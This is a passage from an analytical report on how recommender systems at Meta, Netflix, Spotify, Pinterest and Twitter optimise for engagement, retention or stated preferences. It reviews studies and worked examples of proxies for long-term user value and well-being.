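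Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a ranking change lowered the well-being of one user in 20 by one standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had intentionally built addictive platforms that harmed a young woman, as Moorhouse reported for LADbible. An average effect close to zero could not show whether her claim was true.

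### Back to video, with more controls

Facebook now mixes short videos, called Reels, into the feed, many from accounts the user doesn't follow. This brings back much of the passive viewing that the 2018 change was meant to reduce. Moehring and colleagues, citing Meta's own explanations, say Facebook and Instagram predict how likely people are to tap, watch and otherwise respond, with different predictions for different formats. Meta also surveys Reels viewers about their interests, as the previous section described, but it doesn't make clear in its public explanations how much weight it gives their answers relative to viewing time.

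News has become less visible on Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations with reactions to other posts. A platform can reduce political quarrels by showing less news, but this also hides reporting that takes time to read and may be worth the effort.

Meta's *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) lists controls the company gives users, including a display of time spent, introduced in 2018, and a Quiet Mode that mutes most push notifications. Facebook also has a separate tab that shows posts in date order. Such controls can improve ranking even when few people use them. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on weak signs of dislike, such as taps on the X in the corner of a post. Using the model's predictions raised "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3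 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

The low use of controls doesn't show that people like the default. An internal Meta document from 2021, disclosed in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, compared two default settings for like counts. When Meta showed the counts by default, 0.72 per cent of users hid them. When it hid them by default, 35 per cent left them hidden.

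## Netflix, Spotify and Pinterest: judging a recommendation by what happens later

Users may click on a recommendation within seconds but not cancel a subscription until months later. Netflix and Spotify earn most of their revenue from subscriptions, so they have a direct reason to care whether people will still think the service is worth paying for next year. Pinterest, where people browse and save images of things like recipes, clothes and furniture, sells advertising, but it also needs people to come back. Engineers at all three companies have published methods for ranking items by what happens later.

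Later outcomes are awkward to use. If a service waits 60 days to learn whether a recommendation succeeded, it can't judge anything released in the past two months. A user who sees 50 recommendations a day has also seen 3,000 by then, so her decision to stay is weak evidence about any one of them. In the Pinterest paper *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) add that people's interests change, so a signal that once predicted their return can stop doing so.

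Instead of waiting for the later outcome, companies usually judge a recommendation by a proxy they can observe early. The proxy may predict that outcome badly, and the outcome may itself be a poor sign of value.

### Stars, thumbs and renewals at Netflix

In 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down. Press reports at the time described a gap between what members rated highly and what they watched. A member might give a serious documentary five stars and a silly comedy three, then spend most evenings on comedies.

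This looks like the film-choice experiments, in which people picked serious films for later and light ones for tonight, and it is just as hard to interpret. The member may wish she watched more documentaries, or she may have graded the documentary as a critic would, without wanting another one. A thumbs up is closer to a request for more of the same, which suits a recommender. But at first she could choose only up or down, so she couldn't distinguish a film she would remember for years from one that passed the time pleasantly. In 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs up for titles that members loved.

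Both kinds of rating also usually come soon after viewing. In a blog post, Netflix (2024) distinguished immediate feedback, such as skips, plays, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and additions to a list, from delayed feedback, such as finishing a series or renewing a subscription. Its engineers combine these signals into a reward, a number representing how good a recommendation turned out to be, and train the recommender to make recommendations that score highly.

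*GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a large language model. A ranker that learned only from short-term engagement might recommend too much binge-watching and too little that is new to the member, or favour videos over games. Netflix therefore uses separate models to estimate how strongly each short-term event correlates with long-term outcomes. Those outcomes are noisy and take time to observe, so the models rely on steadier proxies learned from historical data. Netflix then gives events with high estimates more weight when training the ranker.

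In an invented example, members started a reality show 60 times and a drama 40 times. A simple model trained to predict the next choice would give the reality show a probability of 60 per cent. If past data suggest that starting the drama is twice as good a sign for the long term, each of its starts counts double. The totals become 60 and 80, and the drama's probability rises from 40 to 57 per cent.

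The weights depend on correlations, which can mislead. Suppose members who finish a series renew more often. Finishing it may have made them value Netflix more, or keen viewers may be more likely both to finish series and to renew. In the second case, promoting series that people finish won't retain anyone who would otherwise have left. Netflix can test this by randomly changing what members see and comparing renewals, but that requires the long wait the proxy was meant to avoid. *GenRec* also describes the weighting as a way to steer towards both long-term value and "business-aligned behavior".

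### Two months of podcast listening, predicted from the first days

Spotify has published the most detailed account of how to predict a late outcome early. Its older podcast ranking aimed at discoveries, meaning that a listener played part of a show for the first time. A later version multiplied two predictions:

score = chance of a discovery × expected days of listening in the next 60 days

Spotify's researchers score a show by multiplying its clickiness, the chance that someone tries it, by its stickiness, the number of days that person then listens. If 10 per cent of people would try a celebrity chat show and listen on two days, it scores 0.2. If 5 per cent would try a history series but listen on six days, it scores 0.3 and ranks first, although half as many people try it. These figures are invented, but real shows differ about as much. In *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues,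 2023), a quarter of the shows studied averaged 2.6 days or fewer and another quarter averaged 4.6 or more. Shows varied more within categories than between them.

The formula doesn't work for new shows, because nobody has 60 days of data on them. McDonald and colleagues solved this by learning from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. Their data covered 400 shows and 8.77 million listeners' records, each a row of ones and zeros showing which days a person listened. They used half the shows to train the model and half to test it.

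The model first estimates that a new show will perform like the average old one, then updates that estimate every day. Suppose old shows averaged 1.5 days of listening in the first week and 3.5 over the whole period. Each extra 0.1 days in the first week went with an extra 0.4 days overall. A new show averages 1.8 days in its first week, which is 0.3 above average. With a huge audience, the estimate would rise by 3 × 0.4, from 3.5 to 4.7. With a small audience, part of the good start may be luck. If chance adds as much variation to the first-week average as real differences between shows do, the estimate rises only half as far, to 4.1. The real model makes this adjustment using the whole daily pattern at once.

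With a large enough audience, eight days of early listening data accounted for half of the variation in shows' average outcomes, and a month accounted for 95 per cent. A single listener's outcome was harder to predict from the same number of days.

The researchers combined these estimates with a method for choosing what to try next. This is called a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For each show, the software draws a random number from the range of outcomes that are still plausible, then recommends the show with the highest number. A show whose outcome is uncertain sometimes gets a high number and is tried, while a clearly poor show almost never is.

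McDonald and colleagues tested this by replaying real listening records over 180 simulated days. One rival method waited for complete 60-day results, and another scored shows by whether people listened again the next day. The next-day measure did roughly as well as the full method for about a month, so a four-week comparison would have shown little difference. It then stopped improving because it had settled on a small group of shows that were not the best.

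Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in an expanded paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, report a two-month live test on a shelf of recommended podcasts in Spotify's app. The test split hundreds of millions of users into two groups. One got the existing formula, which gave every new show the same default stickiness until complete data arrived, and the other got estimates that used partial data. The tested version ranked shows by their estimated scores, without the random draws.

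Both groups saw nearly the same number of recommendations, but the new estimates changed which new shows people saw. For recently released shows, discoveries per recommendation shown rose by nearly 30 per cent, and listening over the next 60 days rose by more than 50 per cent. Across the whole shelf, people discovered slightly fewer shows, but days of listening rose by 7 per cent and minutes by over 10 per cent. Spotify has since adopted the method for podcast recommendations.

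This is strong evidence that partial data help a company reach a long-term target sooner. The formula in both groups already included stickiness, so the test didn't compare long-term with short-term targets. The measure also counts only listening to the recommended show as a direct result of the recommendation, so the test recorded a gain even if a new podcast replaced another that the person liked just as much.

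Counting days also favours some formats, much as counting minutes favoured long videos on YouTube. A listener who finishes a demanding eight-part history series in one weekend adds two days to the total, while a light daily quiz can add sixty. The history series might have more lasting value, if the listener still thinks about it a year later, but the target doesn't measure that. Spotify's measure can therefore favour a podcast people keep up with over one they only sample, but it doesn't necessarily favour one that takes more effort to follow.

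### Saves and other deliberate actions

Other companies look for early signs in what users do with an item. The workshop participants in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues favoured deliberate actions as signs that people will return. Examples included saves, follows, long comments, event registrations and choosing an emoji reaction over a plain like. But the only public evidence the paper lists for this is YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time, and watching takes little effort. Several platforms also reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. The correlation depended on the wording of the survey and on how the platforms defined retention, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for it.

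In Pinterest's 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues looked at people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day. About 4 per cent of them used it on at least three days in each of the two weeks after. The researchers asked which behaviour on that day predicted this change.

People who browse a lot do more of everything, so at first nearly every kind of activity seemed to predict a return. The researchers then divided each person's actions by the number of images they had seen and compared the result with their own recent rate. After this adjustment, clicks and light engagement with many topics predicted that people would *not* become regular users. Saves remained a good sign, as did exploring related images and engaging deeply with several topics. The workshop's view therefore holds up fairly well on Pinterest, at least for saves. The model was only modestly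 accurate, since given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it would identify the regular user about two times in three.

Wang and colleagues also linked these actions to retention through session length. After someone enlarged and saved an image on the home feed, the session continued for an average of 7.8 more steps, compared with 4.45 from the home feed in general. After sessions of more than five minutes, the typical gap before the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter than after briefer ones.

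The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Someone who is furnishing a flat will save more images, stay longer and come back sooner, whatever Pinterest recommends. Instagram avoided this problem by randomly withholding some notifications, which let it identify the visits that notifications had caused. A quick return is also a doubtful sign of satisfaction, since people who use an app compulsively return quickly too.

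### Pinterest's rewards and penalties

Pinterest used these findings to make three additions to its ranking. The first scores an image by what the user does in the rest of the session, with later actions counting for less. Suppose saves and downloads are worth one point each and lose a tenth of their value with every further step. An image that leads to a save at the first step and a download at the third gets 1 + 0.9² = 1.81 points, even if the user only enlarged the image itself.

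The second addition penalizes images that people enlarge and then leave almost at once without saving or clicking on anything. These images may look better as thumbnails than at full size. The third gives extra weight in training to images that a user engaged with even though they were outside her known interests. For example, a user who came to look for wedding dresses may continue using the site for gardening ideas after the wedding.

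The table gives the results of online experiments on the home feed. Each experiment ran for three to four weeks on 1.5 per cent of traffic. Core users are Pinterest's more active users.

| Addition | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core users | Time spent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned images | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
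| Reward for new interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The reward for deeper sessions also raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1 per cent. The reward for new interests raised saves by 0.42 per cent and increased by 0.18 per cent the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of interest. When Pinterest extended the first reward to notifications, weekly users rose by about 0.11 per cent. Gains this small matter to a large company, though no individual user would notice them.

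For the penalty, Pinterest initially counted an image as abandoned if a user enlarged it for less than one second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less. The home feed was also drawing activity away from other parts of the app. The researchers found that less active users often went on to do something useful after enlarging an image for only half a second, so the penalty had treated some good images as bad. Pinterest lowered the limit to half a second for these users and kept it at one second for core users. In a month-long test of the new version, returns improved for both groups, and people hid or reported fewer images.

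The paper reports no surveys, so the nearest thing to evidence that people liked the feed better is a drop in hides and reports. A session counts as successful if it includes just one search or one enlarged image. All three additions also increased time spent, so the results can't show whether Pinterest would accept shorter visits in exchange for more valuable ones.

The penalty doesn't target easy content either. A photograph of a kitchen takes no effort to enjoy, and looking at it for three seconds is enough to avoid the penalty. Even saving a recipe, which Pinterest treats as a sign of strong intent, takes only one tap, and the user may never look at it again.

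### Visits that fade quickly and visits that last

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) start from the same two selves as the model of users who watch more than they want. In that model, a user comes to the app if a visit is worth it to her and stays away otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues let the frequency of her visits vary, and try to infer from their timing which self brought her back.

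They use a Hawkes process, a mathematical description of events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use the same tool for earthquakes and aftershocks. Each visit to the app temporarily raises the rate of later visits, in two ways. A moreish session creates a strong pull that fades fast, and a valuable session creates a weaker one that lasts. At a time s after a session, that session adds this much to the expected number of visits per day:

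a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)

Here a₁ is the number of further visits that the session's moreishness will eventually cause, and a₂ is the number that its value will cause. The rates b₁ and b₂ control how fast each effect fades. In the model, b₁ is assumed to be larger, so the effect of moreishness fades faster. The total visit rate is the sum of the contributions from all past sessions, plus a constant for visits that would have happened anyway.

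In the invented example below, b₁ is 2 per day and b₂ is 0.1. The gossip session has a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.1, and the cookery session has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.5.

| Time since session | Visits per day added by gossip | Visits per day added by cookery |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 day | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 days | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 7 days | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The gossip session and the cookery session each lead to 0.6 further visits in the long run, so a company that only counted visits would rate them equally. But gossip brings the user back within hours, and after a week cookery has five times as much effect on whether the user returns.

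To separate the two effects, the method describes each item by a known list of numbers for features such as topic and style. Each user has two unknown lists, one for what hooks her and one for what she values. Comparing the items in a session with each list gives a₁ and a₂. The software then searches for the lists and fading rates that make the user's actual pattern of visits most probable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, enough data leaves only one possible answer. The service can then ignore the first list and recommend items that match the second.

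The published test used simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. The researchers recovered these users' hidden preferences from their visits and showed that recommending by estimated value served them much better than recommending by engagement. This shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but the test did not examine whether real people do.

The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one, but it assumes that the fast effect reflects impulse and the slow one reflects value. A cook may return to a recipe three times in an hour because it is useful, and habits can fade slowly. In the phone experiment, people the researchers had paid to cut back were still using their apps less three weeks after the payments stopped. If a scrolling habit lasts that long, this method could misclassify it as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction,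 in which a person may keep coming back whatever her visits are like.

### Coming back without being glad of it

The same objection applies to retention at every company in this section. A subscriber may keep paying because she forgot to cancel, and another user may open an app at every red light without deciding to. A student may stay because her friends are there, as in the collective trap, and would be happier if they all left. A company that gets better at predicting retention may therefore only get better at forming habits.

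Retention still has an advantage over clicks because it can reflect disappointment that drives people away. Longer tests at Facebook and YouTube revealed negative effects of clickbait and tabloid videos that short tests would have missed. However, retention does not measure regret among people who keep coming back.

A company could detect some of this regret by asking a random sample of returning users whether they were glad they had come. It could also gather evidence from behaviour by letting users set limits on their own use. Suppose it offers this tool while testing two rankings. Under the first, 60 per cent of users return each week and a fifth of those set a limit. Under the second, 58 per cent return and a twentieth of those set a limit. The first ranking has higher retention, but only 48 per cent of its users return without setting a limit, compared with 55 per cent for the second.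 Some people who would like a limit won't bother to set one, so the comparison between rankings is more informative than either figure alone.

Paid breaks could help to identify habit. A company or an independent researcher could pay a randomly chosen group of users to stay away from a service for a month, then watch what they do when the payments end. Many should use it less than before if habit was bringing them back, but resume quickly if they found it useful. A survey would be needed to interpret the result, because people may also rush back out of craving, or stay away because they found something better. It would also help to ask how much they would charge for a second break, having experienced the first. To detect whether people use the service because their friends do, the researcher would have to pay whole groups of friends to leave together.

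These tests are too slow and expensive to guide daily ranking. But a company could run them on a few thousand people to check which of its quick signals correlate with visits people wanted, as Spotify used old shows to learn which early listening mattered.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In a field experiment on a large Chinese short-video service, an effort to reduce use increased it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign from spring 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to bed. For about a week, the service ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

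During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Only 18 per cent of that group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so the effect on those who received one because of the boost must have been much larger. The researchers estimated that it increased their late-night use by about 93 per cent.

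The increase then shrank, but total use remained about 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week, long after the boost had stopped.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it, and that their response to the campaign's reminders revealed that interest. The software then began to offer them more entertainment of related kinds. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games in their recommendations was 3.9 per cent higher than in the comparison group, and the share of anime was 2.5 per cent higher. Videos about books were down by 2.4 per cent and current affairs by 1.3 per cent. These are relative changes in small shares, so games rose only from about 3.9 to 4.1 per cent of the feed. The categories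 also don't measure effort, since a video about chess openings may count as a game.

Two other findings fit this explanation. Recommendations rose most in the categories whose viewers already tended to see celebrity videos. Live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, gained no viewing time. However, the researchers could not look inside the recommender or rule out that the celebrities made people like the service more in general. If the software also applied what it learned to the comparison group, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

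Users in the boosted group also watched a larger share of the recommended videos, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a better match between viewers and content. A company that judged the campaign by eight weeks of use would also view it favourably. But the campaign was meant to get people to sleep, and the experiment measured neither their sleep nor their well-being.

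## Twitter and re-ranked feeds: showing people what they say they want

A company can ask people about individual posts and rank posts by their answers. It learns more about each post this way, and sooner, than by waiting months to see who comes back. Researchers outside the platforms have tested this idea, first by surveying Twitter users about their feeds and later by changing what people saw.

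### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and four colleagues audited Twitter's engagement ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a website that pays people for online tasks. Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed, while a cover over the page kept them from reading the tweets. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They left out ads and private tweets.

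Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was about a political or social issue, they also judged its political leaning, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it changed their opinion of either side. Finally, for each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

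The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less. But Twitter's own experiments, including the one with the date-ordered comparison group described earlier, found that the ranked feed increased use. Engagement ranking on Twitter therefore increased use much more than it improved the match between the feed and what users said they wanted.

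The ranked political tweets also contained attacks on the other side more often and left readers with a lower opinion of it. But the ranked feed selected tweets that were more emotional in general, and readers also felt slightly happier after reading them.

The audit measured anger and division, not effort. None of its questions asked how hard a tweet was to follow.

### Fewer angry tweets, and fewer from the other side

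The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random. For example, if a user wanted seven tweets, was indifferent to eight and did not want five, her new feed would contain the seven she wanted and three of the eight, chosen at random.

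Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and readers' own feelings shifted in the same way. It was also less partisan and contained fewer political attacks. Nearly all of the political change came from showing users fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed did not significantly change what readers thought of either side.

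The researchers avoided this side effect by breaking ties in favour of tweets that did not attack the other side, rather than at random. For the user in the example, this could affect only three of the ten tweets, and she had said she was indifferent to all the candidates for those places. The revised feed greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the user's own side.

An earlier study of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023), which the audit discusses, found the opposite pattern for groups based on race or religion. Engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Perhaps people favour their own race or religion on impulse, but favour their own political side on reflection as well.

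The re-ranking was exploratory, whereas the researchers had preregistered the main comparison. They had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome, but it would have to predict most users' answers, which is difficult, as YouTube's surveys showed. The re-ranked feed was bound to match users' stated preferences because it was made of tweets they said they wanted. Nobody used it, so the exercise can't show whether they would have been happier with it.

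### The article people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) gave people recommendations based on their stated preferences. They distinguished between how much someone actually wants to read an article and how much she would ideally want to.

First, 898 people rated news posts on both questions, using a 100-point scale. They also said how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. The researchers used these data to train models that predict actual and ideal preferences from the "now" and "later" answers alone.

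In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave "now" and "later" answers for 42 posts. The software then recommended one of ten other articles to each participant. One group was recommended the article the "actual" model ranked highest for them, another the article the "ideal" model ranked highest, and a third a random article. Participants said whether they would choose to read the article, then had to read it either way. The table covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models ranked different articles highest. Ratings run from 1 to 7.

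| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the "ideal" model's recommendations less but felt better off for having read them. A company that counted clicks would have chosen the "actual" model.

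On a real service, people could ignore recommended articles. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would read about 400 ideal articles or 520 actual ones, so an ideal article would have to benefit its reader 30 per cent more to produce the same total benefit. If the three groups were equal in size, there was also no conflict for about two people in five, because the two models chose the same article for them.

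One result suggests that starting to read can be the main obstacle. Some people turned down the recommended article but then had to read it. Among them, those given an ideal article said they were more likely to read similar ones in future than those given an actual article. People who had chosen to read the recommended article showed no such difference. The researchers had not predicted this, and the contrast between the two groups was only borderline significant.

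The experiment involved a single article about two minutes long. People's statements about using the service again are also weak evidence that they would return, since they had no chance to do so.

### Changing live feeds from a browser

Researchers can use a browser extension to test different rankings on real platforms. As *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains, the extension captures posts before they appear, rescores them and displays them in a new order. Researchers don't need the platform's cooperation, but they have little access to the posts the platform considered and left out.

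The largest of these trials, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, covered Facebook, Reddit and X and had no detectable effect on well-being (see the section on Facebook). Its five rankings followed the researchers' ideas of what is good for society, not the users' stated preferences. Two of them promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value, and the fifth added news.

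Stray and colleagues asked participants four questions about their recent experiences on the platforms. Across the five rankings, experiences were worse by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this decline (0.068 and 0.064). The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones did not significantly worsen experiences, and it reduced hostility between the parties' supporters by 0.042 standard deviations. Re-ranking can therefore make a feed less hostile without making users like it less, but adding content that researchers consider worthy can make the feed less pleasant.

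Time on X rose under four of the rankings but fell under the one that favoured posts with appeal to both parties.

The team also planned to reward "nuance" but dropped that measure because it mostly picked out long comments. A company that wanted to promote demanding posts could likewise end up promoting long ones, since software can measure length far more easily than careful thought.

Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants completed the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The results may also not be final. The team plans further papers on the individual rankings and calls its March 2026 paper an initial one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's newsletter post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

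Other trials have also focused on hostility. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Stray and colleagues, moved polarising posts down people's Twitter feeds for ten days. This improved feelings between the parties' supporters by about two points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in the longer trial. During the 2024 US election, Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 partisans on Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks. One imitated engagement ranking, one was in date order and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to a published summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the third feed reduced exposure to moralised and emotional posts and gave users a more accurate idea of how others discuss politics.

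*The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that comes closer to giving people what they say they want, by letting them re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. None of the trials described here tested stated preferences directly, which would mean randomly giving some people a feed like this for several months, then comparing them with other users on how often they returned and whether they were glad of the time they spent.

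### One minute of scrolling, then ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the two kinds of preference in young American adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts came from high-quality sources, such as established news outlets and scientific journals, and half from low-quality ones, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan sites.

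The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but in the mock feed they did not engage with those sources significantly more than with the others.

This result can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who did not have one. Their test for a gap was also lenient, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that category one coin or none. An even split of ten coins over eight posts is 1.25 coins each, so a person who gave a category one coin was barely below the average. By this test, 34 of the 38 people who completed both tasks had a gap. The two tasks also used different posts, so someone might have clicked on a funny partisan post and then given few coins to a dull one.

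In interviews, the 20 participants each chose and arranged posts from a set of 15 for one of three imaginary people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They talked mostly about balance and accuracy. The researchers then showed them the same posts ordered by the engagement each had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this order less than random feeds did.

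One participant noted that the posts at the top of the engagement feed were brief and visual, like memes, and another said that informative posts were at the bottom. The feeds participants made themselves had longer, more text-based posts. This fits the claim that engagement ranking favours low-effort content, but the evidence is a few people's impressions of 15 posts, in an order that was not personalised to anyone.

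In this study, unlike in the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference did not reduce the mix of political views. But the researchers had deliberately chosen posts from both sides, and participants were choosing for someone else.

Four participants made feeds much like the engagement feed. Two deliberately thought like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. A platform that asks people to pick accurate posts will therefore sometimes get inaccurate ones, even from people who want accuracy.

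### Do people just give flattering answers?

It is slightly embarrassing to tell a researcher that you don't want balanced, accurate news. Stated preferences may therefore reflect how people want to be seen, and people could dislike a feed based on those preferences.

The Twitter audit gives some reason to doubt that a wish to look good fully explains what people say they want. People who wanted to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents, yet the preference-based feed kept about as many of these attacks as Twitter's ranking did. Khambatta's participants also admitted that they enjoyed the worthy articles less.

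Comparing randomly assigned groups removes the effect of exaggeration only if the groups exaggerate equally. If everyone adds half a point to every answer, the difference between groups stays the same. But people may exaggerate how much finance tips helped them more than how much a paternity scandal did, because it is embarrassing to say that gossip made them better off. This could explain some of the 0.71-point gap in feeling better off.

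Researchers can also reduce the problem through the way they ask:

- **Ask about specific posts and hide how they were chosen.** The audit mixed ranked and recent tweets in random order, so participants could not easily favour one feed. Kim and colleagues likewise avoided labels such as "divisive content".
- **Make people choose.** Someone can call every worthy post important on a rating scale, but with ten coins she has to take one from science to give it to celebrity news. The coins have no value outside the study, though, so a flattering answer still costs nothing.
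- **Ask about another person.** Choosing for an imaginary user removes much of the pressure to look good. It also changes the question, because people may choose more wholesome things for others than for themselves.
- **Let the answer take effect.** If people know that their answers will set their own feed for the next month, an insincere answer leaves them with posts they don't want. Letting them revise their choices after a week would also show which wishes survive experience.

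The last approach is the most convincing, but none of the preference studies in this section used it. The phone experiment did something similar when it let people limit their own use.

### Few people press the button

Settings and buttons such as "See less often" also give users a reason to answer honestly, because they expect their feed to change. But few people use them, and those who don't aren't necessarily happy with their feed. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study pointed out that platforms often hide these controls in settings. Users may also not understand what the controls do. The next section covers the limits of TikTok's "not interested" button.

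People can be more active when choosing is easy. In a study that Kim and colleagues discuss, Ekstrand and colleagues (2015) let users of the film site MovieLens switch between recommendation algorithms, and users tried out the alternatives before settling on one. Kim and colleagues' participants wanted similar choices for their feeds, such as sorting posts by reliability or adjusting variety with a slider. The researchers suggest that a language model could also turn a request in ordinary words into a ranking. With either approach, users state a preference for the whole feed instead of judging every post.

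A rarely used button can help a company interpret other users' actions. The Twitter model by Milli and colleagues, introduced in the first section, uses "See less often" this way for notifications that recommend tweets. It assumes that nobody presses the button on a tweet they value.

The method also needs a rough estimate of how people treat tweets they don't value. To get one, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

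Suppose, in an invented example, that users click on 6 per cent of the random notifications. Under the model's assumption that users value none of these, 6 per cent is the click rate for tweets they don't value. If users don't value 50,000 out of 100,000 chosen notifications, those 50,000 should get 3,000 clicks. If the chosen notifications get 8,000 clicks in total, the other 5,000 must be on valued tweets. The probability that a user values a tweet she clicks on is therefore 5,000 ÷ 8,000, or 62.5 per cent.

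Now suppose users press "See less often" after 120 of the 8,000 clicks. By assumption, all 120 presses are on the 3,000 clicked tweets that users don't value, so users reject 4 per cent of those tweets. If users retweet 1,000 of the tweets they click on and reject only two of those, then about 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 of the retweets are of tweets they don't value. The probability that a user values a tweet they retweeted is then 95 per cent. This estimate assumes that users are just as likely to reject a tweet they don't value whether or not they have retweeted it.

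The researchers fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. For each action, the table gives the estimated probability that a user who took it valued the tweet, starting from 50 per cent before any action. The simpler model did not account for people being more likely to press "See less often" after opening a tweet.

| Action | Simpler model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
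| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked on a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Lingered for over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

In the simpler model, most actions count as evidence that the user did not value the tweet. People often open a tweet to see what it is before rejecting it, so rejections are concentrated among opened tweets. In the full model, which corrects for this, lingering for more than 12 seconds is slightly stronger evidence of value than writing a reply, even though lingering takes no deliberate action.

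The researchers judged the model mainly by whether its results looked sensible. They did not test whether its estimates matched users' survey answers or whether people were happier with notifications chosen this way, though they recommend such checks. The model's assumptions also may not hold. A user may like a tweet but press "See less often" because she gets too many notifications of that kind. If Twitter's algorithm had learned to attract clicks with misleading tweets, the method would count some of those extra clicks as evidence of value.

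For low-effort content, the larger weakness is that people rarely reject what merely wastes their time. Someone may watch forty clips, object to none of them and still regret the hour. They have no reason to press "See less often" on any single clip, so a model anchored to that button would rate all forty as valuable to them.

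## TikTok: ranking by viewing time and the European case against it

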